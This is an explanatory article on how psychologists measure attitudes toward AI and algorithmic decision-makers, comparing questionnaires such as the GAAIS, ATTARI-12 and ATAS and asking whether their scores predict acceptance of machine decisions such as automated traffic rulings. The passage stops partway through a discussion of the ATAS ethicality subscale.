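# Attitudes toward algorithmic decision-makers: how they are measured and whether they predict acceptance of machine decisions

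## What is being measured, and what counts as accepting a machine's decision?

Attitudes toward algorithmic decision-makers are people's lasting favourable or unfavourable evaluations of computer systems that make or recommend decisions about people. Such systems help to approve loans, shortlist job applicants, pick tax returns for audit and, in a few places, settle legal disputes. Psychologists measure these attitudes with questionnaires. Respondents rate how far they agree with a series of statements about AI or algorithms, and each receives a score. Researchers use the scores to compare groups and to test whether they predict how a person will respond when a machine decides something. Prediction is harder, partly because researchers disagree about which response to predict.

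People's attitudes toward AI in general can differ from their willingness to accept a particular AI decision. *Richter KI* (Müller, 2026) reports that a group of lawyers in the CSU, Bavaria's governing party, wants AI to start with simple court proceedings, such as traffic offences. A few months earlier, the English High Court judge Joanna Smith had named traffic and parking disputes as cases that AI could decide, according to *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases* (Janes, 2026). Suppose a court adopts the idea, and two drivers, Petra and Jonas, have collided at a red light. Petra likes AI and uses it every day, but she wants a human being to hear her side. Jonas thinks AI will destroy jobs and make a few companies too powerful, but he is happy to let software settle this case because whether the light was red is a question of fact. Petra would score well above Jonas on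 a questionnaire about AI in general, so using their scores to predict which of them would accept the software's decision would give the wrong answer.

Survey respondents disagree about this case. In *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, Fujita and Watamura (2026) gave 1,384 Japanese adults 46 one-sentence disputes and asked who should judge each, on a scale from 1 (definitely AI) to 4 (definitely a human). The red-light crash had the lowest mean, 2.46, and a divorce had the highest, 3.06. But even the crash's mean was barely on the AI side of the scale's midpoint of 2.5, and responses to it were among the most varied in the set (a standard deviation of 0.85).

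### The attitude and its object

Researchers cannot observe an attitude directly, so they infer it from answers to several questions. By convention, they distinguish a cognitive side (what a person believes about the thing), an affective side (what they feel about it) and a behavioural side (what they are inclined to do about it). Petra may believe that software applies traffic law consistently, feel uneasy about a machine judging her, and intend to ask for a human. Her beliefs are favourable but her feelings are not, so her overall score will depend on how many questions of each sort she answers.

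Questionnaires differ in whether they combine the cognitive, affective and behavioural sides of an attitude into one score. The ATTARI-12, from *Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024), has four statements for each side and adds all twelve into a single score. *Attitudes toward smart sports technologies and artificial intelligence* used a 26-item scale for university students, with separate scores for its four cognitive, ten affective and twelve behavioural statements.

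The behavioural component is still self-reported. A statement about wanting to use AI in daily life records an inclination, which is very similar to some of the outcomes that attitudes are supposed to predict. If a researcher uses such statements to predict willingness to use an AI system, part of the correlation comes from asking nearly the same question twice.

An algorithmic decision-maker is a computer system, with or without machine learning, that makes or recommends a decision about people. Much of the earlier research uses "algorithm" more broadly. In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, for example, Dietvorst and Bartels include any tool with a fixed step-by-step decision process, such as a statistical model or an actuarial table. A respondent who reads "AI" today is more likely to think of a chatbot than of an actuarial table, so findings about one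 term do not necessarily apply to the other.

It can matter a good deal whether the system makes the decision or only recommends it. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international centre announced an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). As the AAA describes the procedure, the parties first confirm that the system has summarised their submissions correctly. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises where necessary and issues. Both parties must agree to the arrangement beforehand. Many people who would reject an AI judge might accept this procedure. A survey question about "AI judges" that omits such details lets respondents imagine different procedures.

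### Five outcomes under one name

Studies of "acceptance" measure at least five different things.

The first is approval in principle, meaning whether people think an organisation should use a machine for this kind of decision at all. Dietvorst and Bartels measured it by asking participants how far they would tolerate a company starting to use an algorithm in one of seven domains. Respondents answer as observers and may have no personal stake in the decision.

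Preference for a machine over a human is a comparison, which Fujita and Watamura measured on a four-point scale. Someone who expects software and judges both to do well may give the same answer as someone who expects both to do badly. A person can also approve of automated traffic courts and still prefer a judge. The scale had no neutral option in their first study, so people with no preference had to choose a side, but the researchers added a midpoint in their second.

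When people rate their trust in a verdict, or its fairness, they are judging one output of one system. In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore (2025) told participants about an AI system that examines a bank's records and finds that one loan manager has rejected unusually many mortgage requests from same-sex couples. Participants then rated the statements "I trust the AI's judgement in this case" and "I believe that the AI is being fair in this case".

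Another item in the same experiments measured willingness to act on the verdict by asking whether the bank should investigate the manager on the AI's recommendation. This willingness can differ from trust. A participant who doubts the system may still favour an investigation because it has few downsides, while one who trusts the system may refuse to have anyone investigated on a machine's recommendation alone.

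Reliance means following a machine's advice in an actual task. To measure it, researchers might ask participants to estimate a number, show them the machine's estimate, and record whether they revise their own. Reliance is the only one of the five outcomes that consists of something a person does, and it is possible only for people who have a choice to make. The human arbitrator who receives a draft award can rely on it or rewrite it, but if the court sends Petra an automated ruling, she can only pay, complain or appeal.

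These distinctions matter because the outcomes don't rise and fall together. The first experiment in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* concerned a divorce. Participants expected an algorithmic judge to be faster and cheaper than a human one, but they trusted it less and were much less willing to take the case to court when the judge was an algorithm. The two groups' mean willingness differed by one within-group standard deviation (d = 1.0). If answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the human-judge group was more willing to go to court than about 84% of the algorithm group.

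That result bears on a forecast by Geoffrey Vos, who was the senior civil judge in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial intelligence could become the preferred judge of minor disputes*, Vos expects people to want machines to decide small disputes once they understand how much quicker and cheaper that will be. Participants in the divorce experiment already understood this and were still reluctant. But divorce and traffic accidents are at opposite ends of Fujita and Watamura's ranking, so Vos may still be right about small disputes.

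*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* cites two experiments in its literature review that measured different opinions of machine decisions. In one, 958 Dutch participants rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters. In the other, by Chen and colleagues, participants rated a human judge's decisions as procedurally fairer than a robot judge's in consumer arbitration, bail and sentencing. These results are compatible, because someone can find a machine's decisions more useful and still think a human judge's are fairer. The experiments also used different cases and samples, which may also explain part of the difference.

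### From answers to a score

Most of the questionnaires consist of items, which are short statements with a rating scale, commonly from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some items are favourable to AI and others are unfavourable, such as "I think artificial intelligence is dangerous" from the 20-item General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS). Researchers reverse-code this item by subtracting the answer from 6, which turns a 5 into a 1, so that a higher number always means a more favourable view.

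Mixing favourable and unfavourable items reduces the bias from people who agree with whatever they read. Half the items on the ATTARI-12 are unfavourable and reverse-coded, so someone who answers 5 to every item gets a neutral mean of 3. The 26-item student scale has no reverse-coded items, so the same answers give the most favourable score possible, 130 out of 130.

A subscale is a group of questionnaire items with its own score. The GAAIS has a positive subscale of twelve items and a negative one of eight. Scores on the negative subscale are easy to misread because researchers reverse-code its items, so a high score indicates few worries about AI.

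A correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Its square is the share of variance the two have in common. A correlation of 0.4 between attitude and acceptance therefore means that attitude accounts for 16% of the variance in acceptance, with the rest due to other factors, including measurement error. This improves predictions about a single person only modestly. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 63 of every 100 people with above-average attitudes would also show above-average acceptance, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Two attitude questionnaires can overlap much more than this. Stein and colleagues found that ATTARI-12 scores correlated at 0.60 with attitudes toward voice assistants and at 0.68 with attitudes toward robots, which correspond to 36% and 46% of the variance. Because these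 correlations are between attitudes, they don't show how well an attitude predicts an action.

Factor analysis identifies a small number of underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations among many items. Fujita and Watamura applied it to their 46 disputes and settled on two dimensions, one for institutional matters such as data leaks, patents and contracts, and one for interpersonal matters such as divorce, custody and assault. How many dimensions to recognise is partly a matter of judgement. The first accounted for 57.3% of the variance and the second for 4.2%, and the two correlated at about 0.8. Fujita and Watamura call that correlation moderate, but it means the two dimensions share about 65% of their variance. The result could equally be read as a single general preference for human or machine judges, with a smaller distinction between kinds of dispute within it.

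Researchers also want to know whether the items of a scale hang together, and the usual index is Cronbach's alpha. Its standardised form needs only two quantities, the number of items k and the mean correlation r between pairs of items:

α = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For six items with a mean correlation of 0.375, the numerator is 6 × 0.375 = 2.25 and the denominator is 1 + 5 × 0.375 = 2.875, so alpha is about 0.78. Many researchers treat 0.7 as the minimum acceptable value. *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Arees, Guntín and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar alpha, 0.81, for a negative subscale cut to six items. By the formula, that corresponds to a mean correlation of about 0.41.

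Alpha rises with the number of items even when the items are no more strongly correlated. Twelve items with the same mean correlation of 0.375 would reach 0.88, and twenty would reach 0.92. A high alpha also doesn't show that respondents were paying attention, because someone who clicks the same box 46 times gives perfectly consistent answers. Fujita and Watamura excluded 616 of their original 2,000 respondents for failing attention checks. Excluding them barely changed alpha for the institutional disputes, which went from 0.976 to 0.972, but the gap between the two kinds of dispute, the study's main result, grew from d = 0.69 to d = 0.84.

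### Why attitudes should predict acceptance

The expectation comes largely from two older theories. In the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, the immediate cause of an action is the intention to perform it. That intention depends on the person's attitude toward the action, what they think other people expect (the subjective norm), and whether they believe they can do it (perceived behavioural control). Petra's decision to opt for automated judgment would thus depend on how she evaluates that option, what her family would think of it, and whether she feels able to present her case to a machine.

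The attitude in Ajzen's theory is toward the action, in this case letting software settle one's own collision. A general attitude toward AI is less directly related to that action. Fujita and Watamura follow the same reasoning when they expect domain-specific attitudes to predict acceptance most directly and personality to have a more remote influence. Bock and Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2025) also followed it in *Development and validation of the Attitudes Toward Algorithms Scale*, drawing on theories of behavioural intention to build a questionnaire specifically about algorithms that make decisions (the ATAS).

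In the technology acceptance model, which the information-systems researcher Fred Davis developed in the 1980s, the two main beliefs are that a technology is useful and that it is easy to use. Its successor, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, adds social influence and facilitating conditions, as Arees and colleagues note. Davis studied employees adopting office software, where the person who uses the tool also benefits from it. A judge who works from a machine's draft is in roughly that position, but the software may be extremely useful to the court without being of any use to the driver who receives the ruling. The model therefore suits reliance by professionals better than acceptance by the people they judge.

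Both theories place several steps between a general attitude and an action, and the prediction weakens at each step. In a hypothetical case, the general attitude correlates at 0.5 with the specific attitude, the specific attitude at 0.6 with intention, and intention at 0.5 with behaviour. If the influence runs only along this chain, the general attitude correlates with behaviour at 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15 and explains about 2% of its variance. On this reasoning, a general AI questionnaire should predict approval in principle best and reliance worst, even if every link in the chain is fairly strong.

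### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Research on acceptance began with experiments rather than questionnaires. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which participants chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Participants who had first watched the algorithm make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. This preference for human judgement over an algorithm's equal or better judgement is called algorithm aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues described the opposite preference, algorithm appreciation, in which people followed identical advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) reviews the literature that followed and concludes that attitudes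 vary widely between individuals and with the context.

Both lines of work compared conditions more than people. The experimenter changes the label on the advice, or what participants see beforehand, and compares group averages. This is a sound way to measure a label's effect, but it reveals little about who in each group accepted the machine's advice, and differences within a group can be far larger than the difference between groups. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports a recent experiment of this kind with 302 participants. Those who considered an AI in a moral compliance role expressed a stronger preference for AI than those who considered one that makes moral decisions (means of 46.9 and 34.5, standard deviations of 38 and 35). These figures imply that the AI's role accounts for about 3% of the variance in preference. The other 97%, some of which is noise,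 is variation among people who considered the same role. The researchers also measured prior attitudes toward AI, which were associated with higher ratings of the AI's ethicality, but they used them as a control variable, to show that the role's effect on those ratings held after accounting for those attitudes.

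## Which questionnaires measure attitudes toward AI in general?

People can respond very differently to the same machine in the same role, and researchers who want to know why need to measure each person's existing attitude toward AI. Psychologists have published at least ten questionnaires for this purpose since 2020, ranging from four to twenty items. Some developers chose items by reading and discussing them, while others deleted those that did not fit a statistical model. Most items are about whether AI as a whole is exciting, useful, frightening or good for humanity, and very few mention a machine that makes a decision about a person.

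### Robot questionnaires reworded for AI

Some of the items are older than the current interest in AI. In 2006 Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues published the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS), which has 14 items on unease about robots at work, in conversation and in society. One item is "I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot". Another is about hating the idea of robots or artificial intelligences making judgments about things, so this research has covered machine judgment almost from the start. In 2012 Nomura's group added the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire, which has 30 items on trust, fear and ethical objections to humanoid robots.

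In 2021 Persson and colleagues reworded the NARS items to refer to AI, creating the Negative Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale. Their factor analysis suggested three groups of items, about concrete uses of AI, hypothetical uses, and emotions and relationships with AI. Rewording saves work, but some items fit AI badly. For example, an item about feeling nervous while standing in front of a robot makes little sense for a model that scores loan applications. Stein and colleagues also point to evidence that people evaluate a digital mind differently once they can see it, which is a reason to measure attitudes toward robots and disembodied AI separately.

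A discomfort scale also doesn't separate people who are enthusiastic about AI from those who are indifferent to it, because both may score low. Researchers need to tell these groups apart to predict who will welcome a machine's decision.

### New items for AI

In *Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Schepman and Rodway wrote their items from scratch. They thought older technology-acceptance questionnaires were unsuitable because they assume a consumer who chooses whether to adopt a product. But governments and large organisations often introduce AI without consulting the people who will have to deal with it.

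Schepman and Rodway developed the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) from hopes and worries that recurred in opinion surveys and press coverage, which they turned into 16 favourable and 16 unfavourable statements. In May 2019, 100 British workers recruited online responded to all 32 statements. The researchers excluded one man who had failed all 11 attention checks, then removed seven statements that had very low correlations with several others. They ran a factor analysis on the remaining 25 and found two factors. They dropped four statements that were only weakly related to either factor and one that was about equally related to both, which left 20 items, twelve positive and eight negative.

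A typical positive item is "I would like to use Artificial Intelligence in my own job", and a typical negative one is "Organisations use Artificial Intelligence unethically". Respondents answer from 1 to 5, and researchers average each subscale separately. At this first validation, alpha was 0.88 for the positive subscale and 0.83 for the negative one. The sample of 99 people was small for sorting 25 items into factors, at about four respondents per item, so a different sample of workers could have led to a different selection of items. But Schepman and Rodway (2022) tested the finished questionnaire on new respondents in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, and the results supported the division into two subscales.

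In the original study, the same workers also read one-line descriptions of 42 AI applications taken from newspaper stories, and rated how comfortable they would be with each and how capable AI was at it compared with humans. Comfort was a strong predictor of GAAIS scores, and perceived capability was a weaker one. People were least comfortable with a system that listens to couples' conversations to predict whether they will break up. Ethically sensitive applications in general caused more discomfort than their rated capability would predict. A high GAAIS score therefore seems to reflect comfort with AI more than belief in its capability, so someone who is sure a machine would decide competently could still score low.

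### Scales of four or five items

Twenty items are too many for a large survey that covers dozens of topics. Sindermann and colleagues published a five-item alternative in 2021, the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI), in German, Chinese and English. Respondents rate each item from 0 to 10. The acceptance subscale has two items, on whether respondents trust AI and whether it will benefit humankind. The fear subscale has three, on whether they fear AI, whether it will destroy humankind and whether it will cause many job losses.

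The ATAI's reliability is low by the usual standards. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy*, Nagel, Hollmann and colleagues (2026) report alphas of 0.65 for acceptance and 0.66 for fear. In *Developing and Validating the Arabic Version*, Barajeeh, Yankouskaya and colleagues (2025) report 0.68 and 0.74 from 249 Arabic-speaking adults. Stein and colleagues cite poor reliability as one reason they wanted a new scale.

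The ATAI has lower alphas than the GAAIS mostly because its subscales have fewer items. By the formula for standardised alpha, two items with an alpha of 0.65 must correlate at about 0.48, and three items with an alpha of 0.66 at about 0.39 on average. The same formula gives a mean correlation of about 0.38 for either GAAIS subscale. The ATAI's items therefore correlate with each other at least as strongly as the GAAIS's do.

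Low reliability still matters for prediction, whatever its cause, because random error in a score weakens its correlation with other measures. Suppose attitude and acceptance truly correlate at 0.5 and a researcher measures acceptance without error. If the attitude scale has a reliability of 0.65, the expected correlation is 0.5 × √0.65, or about 0.40. If its reliability is 0.93, the expected correlation is about 0.48. Some of the weak correlations between attitudes and acceptance in the literature may be due to short questionnaires.

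Grassini objects in *Development and validation of the AI Attitude Scale (AIAS-4)* that the items about destroying or benefiting humankind describe extreme outcomes and may miss the mix of optimism and specific worries that many people have. Grassini's own scale began in 2023 with five items, several derived from the technology acceptance model. Respondents said on a scale from 1 to 10 whether AI would improve their lives, whether it would improve their work, whether they would use it in future, whether it was positive for humanity and whether it was a threat to humans.

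In a sample of 230 British adults, the reverse-coded item about a threat correlated with the other four at only 0.15 to 0.34, while those four correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.77. Grassini deleted it, which raised alpha from 0.83 to 0.90, and then confirmed the four-item version with 300 Americans. All four remaining statements are favourable, so the scale cannot offset a tendency to agree. It also no longer covers fear of AI, which Grassini suggests the deleted item may have measured instead of general attitude. Jonas, the driver who thinks AI will destroy jobs but would let software settle his case, might register his worry on the ATAI, but on the AIAS-4 he could express it only indirectly, by giving low ratings to AI's effects on his work or on humanity.

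### Scales for large language models

The ATAI has also been adapted into two scales for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One scale (AT-GLLM) covers such models in general, and the other (AT-PLLM) covers the model the respondent uses most. Each uses the ATAI's five items with "AI" replaced. *Developing and Validating the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale* reports a test of the original scales on 526 British adults aged 18 to 45, with alphas between 0.78 and 0.79. Barajeeh and colleagues found alphas between 0.67 and 0.75 for the Arabic version. *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version*, by AlShakhsi, Yankouskaya and colleagues, reports a test with 576 respondents that also supported separate acceptance and fear factors.

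Barajeeh and colleagues argue that attitudes toward these models should be measured separately because people form them through use, whereas attitudes toward AI in general come more from the media. This is plausible, but replacing one noun has produced some odd items. Respondents to the AT-PLLM rate how much they agree that the chatbot they use most "will destroy humankind". It is also doubtful whether someone's opinion of a chatbot that improves their emails is a good guide to how they would react if an employer used a similar model to reject their application, because they would no longer be directing the model and its output would determine what happens to them.

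### Thoughts, feelings and intentions in one score

Stein and colleagues objected that some existing scales, such as the 21-item AI Anxiety Scale, covered only negative attitudes. They thought others divided attitudes into too many scores or were too long for a survey with many other questions, and that none was designed around the distinction between what people believe, feel and intend. For the ATTARI-12, they wrote 24 statements, then discussed them and cut half before collecting data, removing any that were ambiguous, too specific or too similar to another. Schepman and Rodway, by contrast, used the pattern of answers to determine their scale's content.

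Chemnitz University of Technology's *ATTARI* page gives the questionnaire's full wording. Typical items are "AI offers solutions to many world problems" for belief, "I am afraid of AI" for feeling and "I prefer technologies that do not feature AI" for intention. The items follow a short definition of AI. Stein and colleagues treat this definition as part of the questionnaire because respondents would otherwise use their own.

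Among 490 Americans recruited online, the twelve items had an alpha of 0.93. The scores were almost unrelated to a measure of how much people try to make a good impression (r = 0.04), which is reassuring because some respondents may want to seem modern. To test whether scores are stable over time, a second study had 150 students at the University of Würzburg complete a German version twice, on average 31 days apart. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.80.

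This retest correlation shows whether attitudes last. Alpha cannot show this, because a passing mood could make all twelve answers consistent within one sitting. A scale that measures a lasting attitude should put people in much the same order a month later. A standard correction for measurement error divides the retest correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With alphas of about 0.90 at both sittings, this gives 0.80 / 0.90, or roughly 0.89. These students' attitudes toward AI were therefore very stable over a month. However, the sample was narrow (113 of the 150 were women, and all studied the same kind of subject), and a month is short compared with the pace at which AI has been changing.

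The shorter ATTARI-WHE covers work, healthcare and education. Gnambs, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, took three favourable statements from the ATTARI-12, one each about belief, feeling and intention, and adapted them to each area, making nine items. They left out unfavourable statements to save time. In May 2024 they invited 4,000 members of a German panel to respond on a scale from 0 to 4, and 1,083 gave usable answers. Alpha was 0.76 for work, 0.83 for healthcare, 0.78 for education and 0.89 for all nine items together. They did not give the questionnaire to the same people twice, so its stability over time is unknown.

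People answered differently from one area to another, even though the wording was nearly identical. Scores for healthcare and education correlated at 0.51, so they shared about a quarter of their variance. A general score may therefore be a poor predictor of reactions to an automated court or hiring system, since the scale covers neither area.

Answers also depended on how much respondents would commit to by agreeing. The average rating was 2.81 for the statement that AI offers good solutions in medicine and nursing, but only 2.29 for preferring a technology with AI to treat a serious illness. Some people who approve of medical AI in principle evidently hesitate to choose it for themselves, a difference that a total score doesn't show.

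### Rasch analysis and the AI Attitudes Inventory

Factor analysis and alpha both start from the correlations between items, whereas Rasch analysis starts from a prediction about how each person should answer each item. It places people and items on the same line. A person's position is how favourable they are toward AI, and an item's position is how favourable someone must be before they are likely to agree with it. In Schepman and Rodway's first survey, 86 of the 99 workers agreed that AI has many beneficial applications, while only 23 would entrust their life savings to an AI investment system. The item about applications would therefore sit low on the line, and the item about life savings much higher.

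If an item has only two possible answers, the model is:

P(agree) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's position and b is the item's. When the two are equal, the person has a 50% chance of agreeing. The chance is 73% for a person one unit above the item, 88% for a person two units above, and 27% for a person one unit below. Nothing else about the person should affect the chance of agreeing. For items with five possible answers, researchers can use a version of the model with a separate position for each step from one answer to the next.

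Researchers then check real answers against these predictions. An item fits badly if enthusiasts agree with it hardly more often than sceptics do, or if young people agree with it more than older people who are equally favourable overall. Researchers delete the worst items and rerun the model, repeating this until the rest fit. They can then justify adding up the answers, because under the model the total contains all the information the items give about a person's position. They can also see whether the items are spread along the whole line or bunched where most people would agree.

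Psychologists in New Zealand and Saudi Arabia used this method to build the AI Attitudes Inventory (AIAI), published in 2025. They began with 96 candidate items. Fifty-two were new, and the researchers reworded the other 44 from the NARS and the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire with help from ChatGPT. In January 2024, 604 American adults aged 18 to 89 rated all 96 items from 1 (not agree at all) to 5 (completely agree).

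The researchers first reverse-coded the unfavourable items, put all 96 items into one model and deleted those that fitted worst. After 82 deletions the remaining 14 items fitted, but all were favourable. Deleting some unfavourable items had left the others with less in common with the rest of the set, so they fitted worse and were deleted too. The researchers started again with separate models for the 42 favourable and 54 unfavourable items, and reduced each group to eight.

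The researchers used their own judgment as well as statistics to choose the items. They removed the statement that something bad might happen if people become over-dependent on AI, because almost nobody could disagree with it. Six of the eight remaining negative items begin with "I am", as in "I am concerned that AI will harm humanity and society", and the model fitted only after the researchers had combined these six into a single block. Combining them lowered a reliability index similar to alpha only from 0.86 to 0.85.

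Alpha was 0.93 for the AIAI's positive subscale and 0.91 for its negative subscale, higher than for either GAAIS subscale when the GAAIS was first validated. The two AIAI scores correlated at only −0.29, so the researchers report them separately. They did not test whether the scores are stable over time or compare them with people's behavior.

### Short scales from 2025 and 2026

Later projects have used similar methods to shorten questionnaires. Schepman and Rodway (2026), in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, cut the GAAIS to ten items. They chose the items using factor analysis, Rasch analysis and their own reading of the content, with data from three earlier samples of about 300 people each. They then tested the short scale on a representative British sample of 500 in 2024. The two subscales remained, and both predicted how comfortable people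 were with seven types of AI application. The 2024 sample is far better than the original sample of 99 workers, but the ten items could only come from the twenty selected using those workers' answers.

In *Measuring public opinion towards artificial intelligence*, Novotny, Weber and colleagues (2025) built GAIA-6, a six-item scale that gives one overall score. They tested it with 1,001 people in Germany and 3,091 in the United States, much larger samples than most of the other scales had at their first validation. Scores predicted acceptance of several AI applications. According to the University of Munich (LMU) project page *Measuring attitudes towards AI*, the scale is meant for the large survey panels that governments rely on, and the group planned to include an adapted version in a nationally representative Dutch panel in late 2025.

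*Can We Assess Attitudes Toward AI with Single Items?*, by Montag and Ali, tested one question on positive attitudes and one on negative attitudes alongside the ATAI and the GAAIS. Cronbach's alpha can't be calculated for a single question, so researchers have to ask the same people twice to estimate its reliability.

### How many items are about machines that decide?

Schepman and Rodway's original 32 statements included two about decisions by AI. Only 29 of the 99 workers agreed that "Some complex decisions are best left to artificially intelligent systems", and 47 disagreed. A ban on AI making life-or-death decisions was favoured by 67 and opposed by 12. Schepman and Rodway dropped both statements. Of the twelve items they dropped in total, one was related to both factors about equally, and the other eleven had weak correlations or weak links to the factors. At least one of the two statements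 must therefore have been a poor indicator of people's general attitude. In a sample this small that could be chance, but it is what one would expect if opinions about machine decisions were partly separate from opinions about AI. If so, selecting items for consistency may remove content that would help to predict acceptance.

Unlike the other scales, the AIAI has items about AI making decisions. One positive item is about trusting AI "to make fair and transparent decisions that affect me or others". One negative item, "I would hate the idea that AI was making judgments about things", comes from the 2006 robot scale. These items make the AIAI more relevant to algorithmic decision-makers, but any correlation between its scores and trust in an AI's verdict would arise partly because the two measures contain similar questions.

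On the other scales, the closest items concern trusting AI or choosing a technology that contains it. Suppose Petra uses AI every day but objects to a machine judging her and wants a human to hear her side. She could truthfully give the most favourable answer to all four items of the AIAS-4, so her score would not reflect her objection.

| Scale | Items and answers | Scores | Validation sample | Cronbach's alpha | Items about a machine deciding about a person |
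|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAAIS | 20, from 1 to 5 | Positive, negative | 99 UK workers | 0.88, 0.83 | None |
| ATAI (Arabic-speaking sample) | 5, from 0 to 10 | Acceptance, fear | 249 adults | 0.68, 0.74 | None |
| AIAS-4 | 4, from 1 to 10 | One | 230 UK and 300 US adults | 0.90 (UK) | None |
| ATTARI-12 | 12, from 1 to 5 | One | 490 US adults, 150 German students | 0.93 (US) | None |
| ATTARI-WHE | 9, from 0 to 4 | Work, healthcare, education, total | 1,083 German adults | 0.76, 0.83, 0.78, 0.89 | None |
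| AIAI | 16, from 1 to 5 | Positive, negative | 604 US adults | 0.93, 0.91 | One, plus one about AI judging "things" |
| AT-GLLM and AT-PLLM | 5 each, from 0 to 10 | Acceptance, fear | 526 UK adults | 0.78 to 0.79 | None |

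## Which questionnaires ask about machines that decide?

Someone who drafts emails with AI can correct the result, ignore it or stop using the program, but someone whose loan application an AI rejects has none of these options. Whether people like AI as a tool therefore depends mostly on how well it works for them. Whether they approve of it as a decision-maker also depends on whether it treats people alike, who answers for its errors, and whether a machine should make that kind of decision at all. A person who uses AI every day may therefore still not want it to judge them.

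*Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (Pew Research Center, 2018) described a public debate about using algorithms to make important decisions. Supporters expected algorithms to decide more accurately than people and with less human bias, and critics feared they would reinforce existing biases while appearing neutral. Most general AI questionnaires have no item that supporters and critics would have to answer differently.

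### The Attitudes Toward Algorithms Scale

The Attitudes Toward Algorithms Scale (ATAS) has items about machines that decide. Earlier research had recorded how people perceive and use decision-making algorithms but had explained little about why. Theories such as Ajzen's suggested that attitudes were the explanation, but there was no suitable measure of attitudes toward algorithmic decision-making, so Bock and Rosenthal-von der Pütten developed the ATAS and validated it across three studies. They concluded that laypeople's attitudes come from beliefs about how objective these systems are, how ethical they are and how well they perform.

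The scale has 17 items. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) used a German version, with answers from 1 to 7, in a simulated hiring task. Six items make up the objectivity subscale, including "Algorithms do not favor anyone". Seven make up the ethicality subscale, including "Algorithms should not make morally difficult decisions", and all seven are reverse-coded. The remaining four are about performance, specifically algorithms' ability to analyse more data than humans and do it faster. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach left out these four because they did not expect the experiment to affect answers to them.

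Jonas, who is happy to let software settle his case, would probably agree with the objectivity item. Petra might agree with it too, and this points to a limit of measuring beliefs. In Ajzen's theory, a belief contributes to an attitude according to how strongly the person holds it and how good or bad they consider its content:

attitude ∝ sum over all beliefs of (strength of belief × value placed on it)

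Jonas wants the court to apply the traffic rules identically to everyone, so a machine that favours nobody suits him. Petra wants someone to consider her circumstances, so a machine that makes no exceptions may be no use to her. They could have identical objectivity scores but opposite views of the automated court, because the item measures how strongly they believe the machine is objective, not how much they value its objectivity.

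The ethicality item is close to a statement of disapproval in principle, so it overlaps with one of the outcomes that attitudes are supposed to predict. The objectivity item also overlaps with ratings of a verdict's fairness, but less so, because the item concerns algorithms in general and the rating concerns one case. Willingness to act on a verdict, and especially reliance, would be stricter tests of the scale.

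Bock and Rosenthal-von der Pütten call the ATAS a universal scale, and they count everything from personal entertainment to criminal justice as algorithmic decision-making. A respondent who agrees that algorithms favour no one may be thinking of film recommendations or of prison sentences. This breadth makes scores comparable between studies, but it relies on people having much the same opinion about different kinds of decision. That is doubtful, since German panel members' attitudes toward AI in healthcare and in education shared only about a quarter of their variance.

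### Ambivalent or undecided?

Bock and Rosenthal-von der Pütten found that lay attitudes toward algorithmic decisions are ambivalent, meaning that people hold favourable and unfavourable views at the same time. An average score can be nearly the same for an ambivalent person and for someone with no strong view. For example, someone might answer 7 to the four performance items and 6 to the six objectivity items, but get the lowest possible score, 1, on each of the seven ethicality items after reverse-coding. Their average over all 17 items is (28 + 36 + 7) / 17, or about 4.2. Someone with hardly any opinion who answers 4 to everything gets 4.0. These two people might well respond differently to a real case. The first could accept an automated parking fine and refuse an automated custody ruling, whereas the second might go along with either.

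Schepman and Rodway also describe public attitudes toward AI as ambivalent, and think a general scale should capture this. Their questionnaire does so by giving separate positive and negative scores. The subscales of the ATAS also show what the ambivalence is about.

A sample's average scores can look ambivalent even when no individual is. If half the sample thinks algorithms are objective and has no moral objection to them, and the other half believes the reverse, the averages will be middling although everyone has a consistent view. Telling this apart from real ambivalence requires looking at the pattern of each person's answers. The wording of the items can also make respondents look ambivalent. The published objectivity item is favourable to algorithms and all the ethicality items are unfavourable, so a respondent who tends to agree with any statement will appear to believe that algorithms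 are impartial but morally unfit to decide.

ATAS scores are easy to misread. In the hiring study, the mean was about 4.5 for objectivity and 5.1 for ethicality, both above the midpoint of 4. If the ethicality mean is reverse-coded, participants were fairly favourable on both counts. If it is an average of the raw answers, they leaned toward thinking algorithms objective but agreed with the moral objections. Comparing ATAS results across studies therefore requires checking whether the ethicality scores are reverse-coded.

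### What a low alpha means for the ethicality score

In the hiring study, Cronbach's alpha was 0.783 for objectivity and 0.615 for ethicality. The formula for standardised alpha can be rearranged to give the mean correlation between items:

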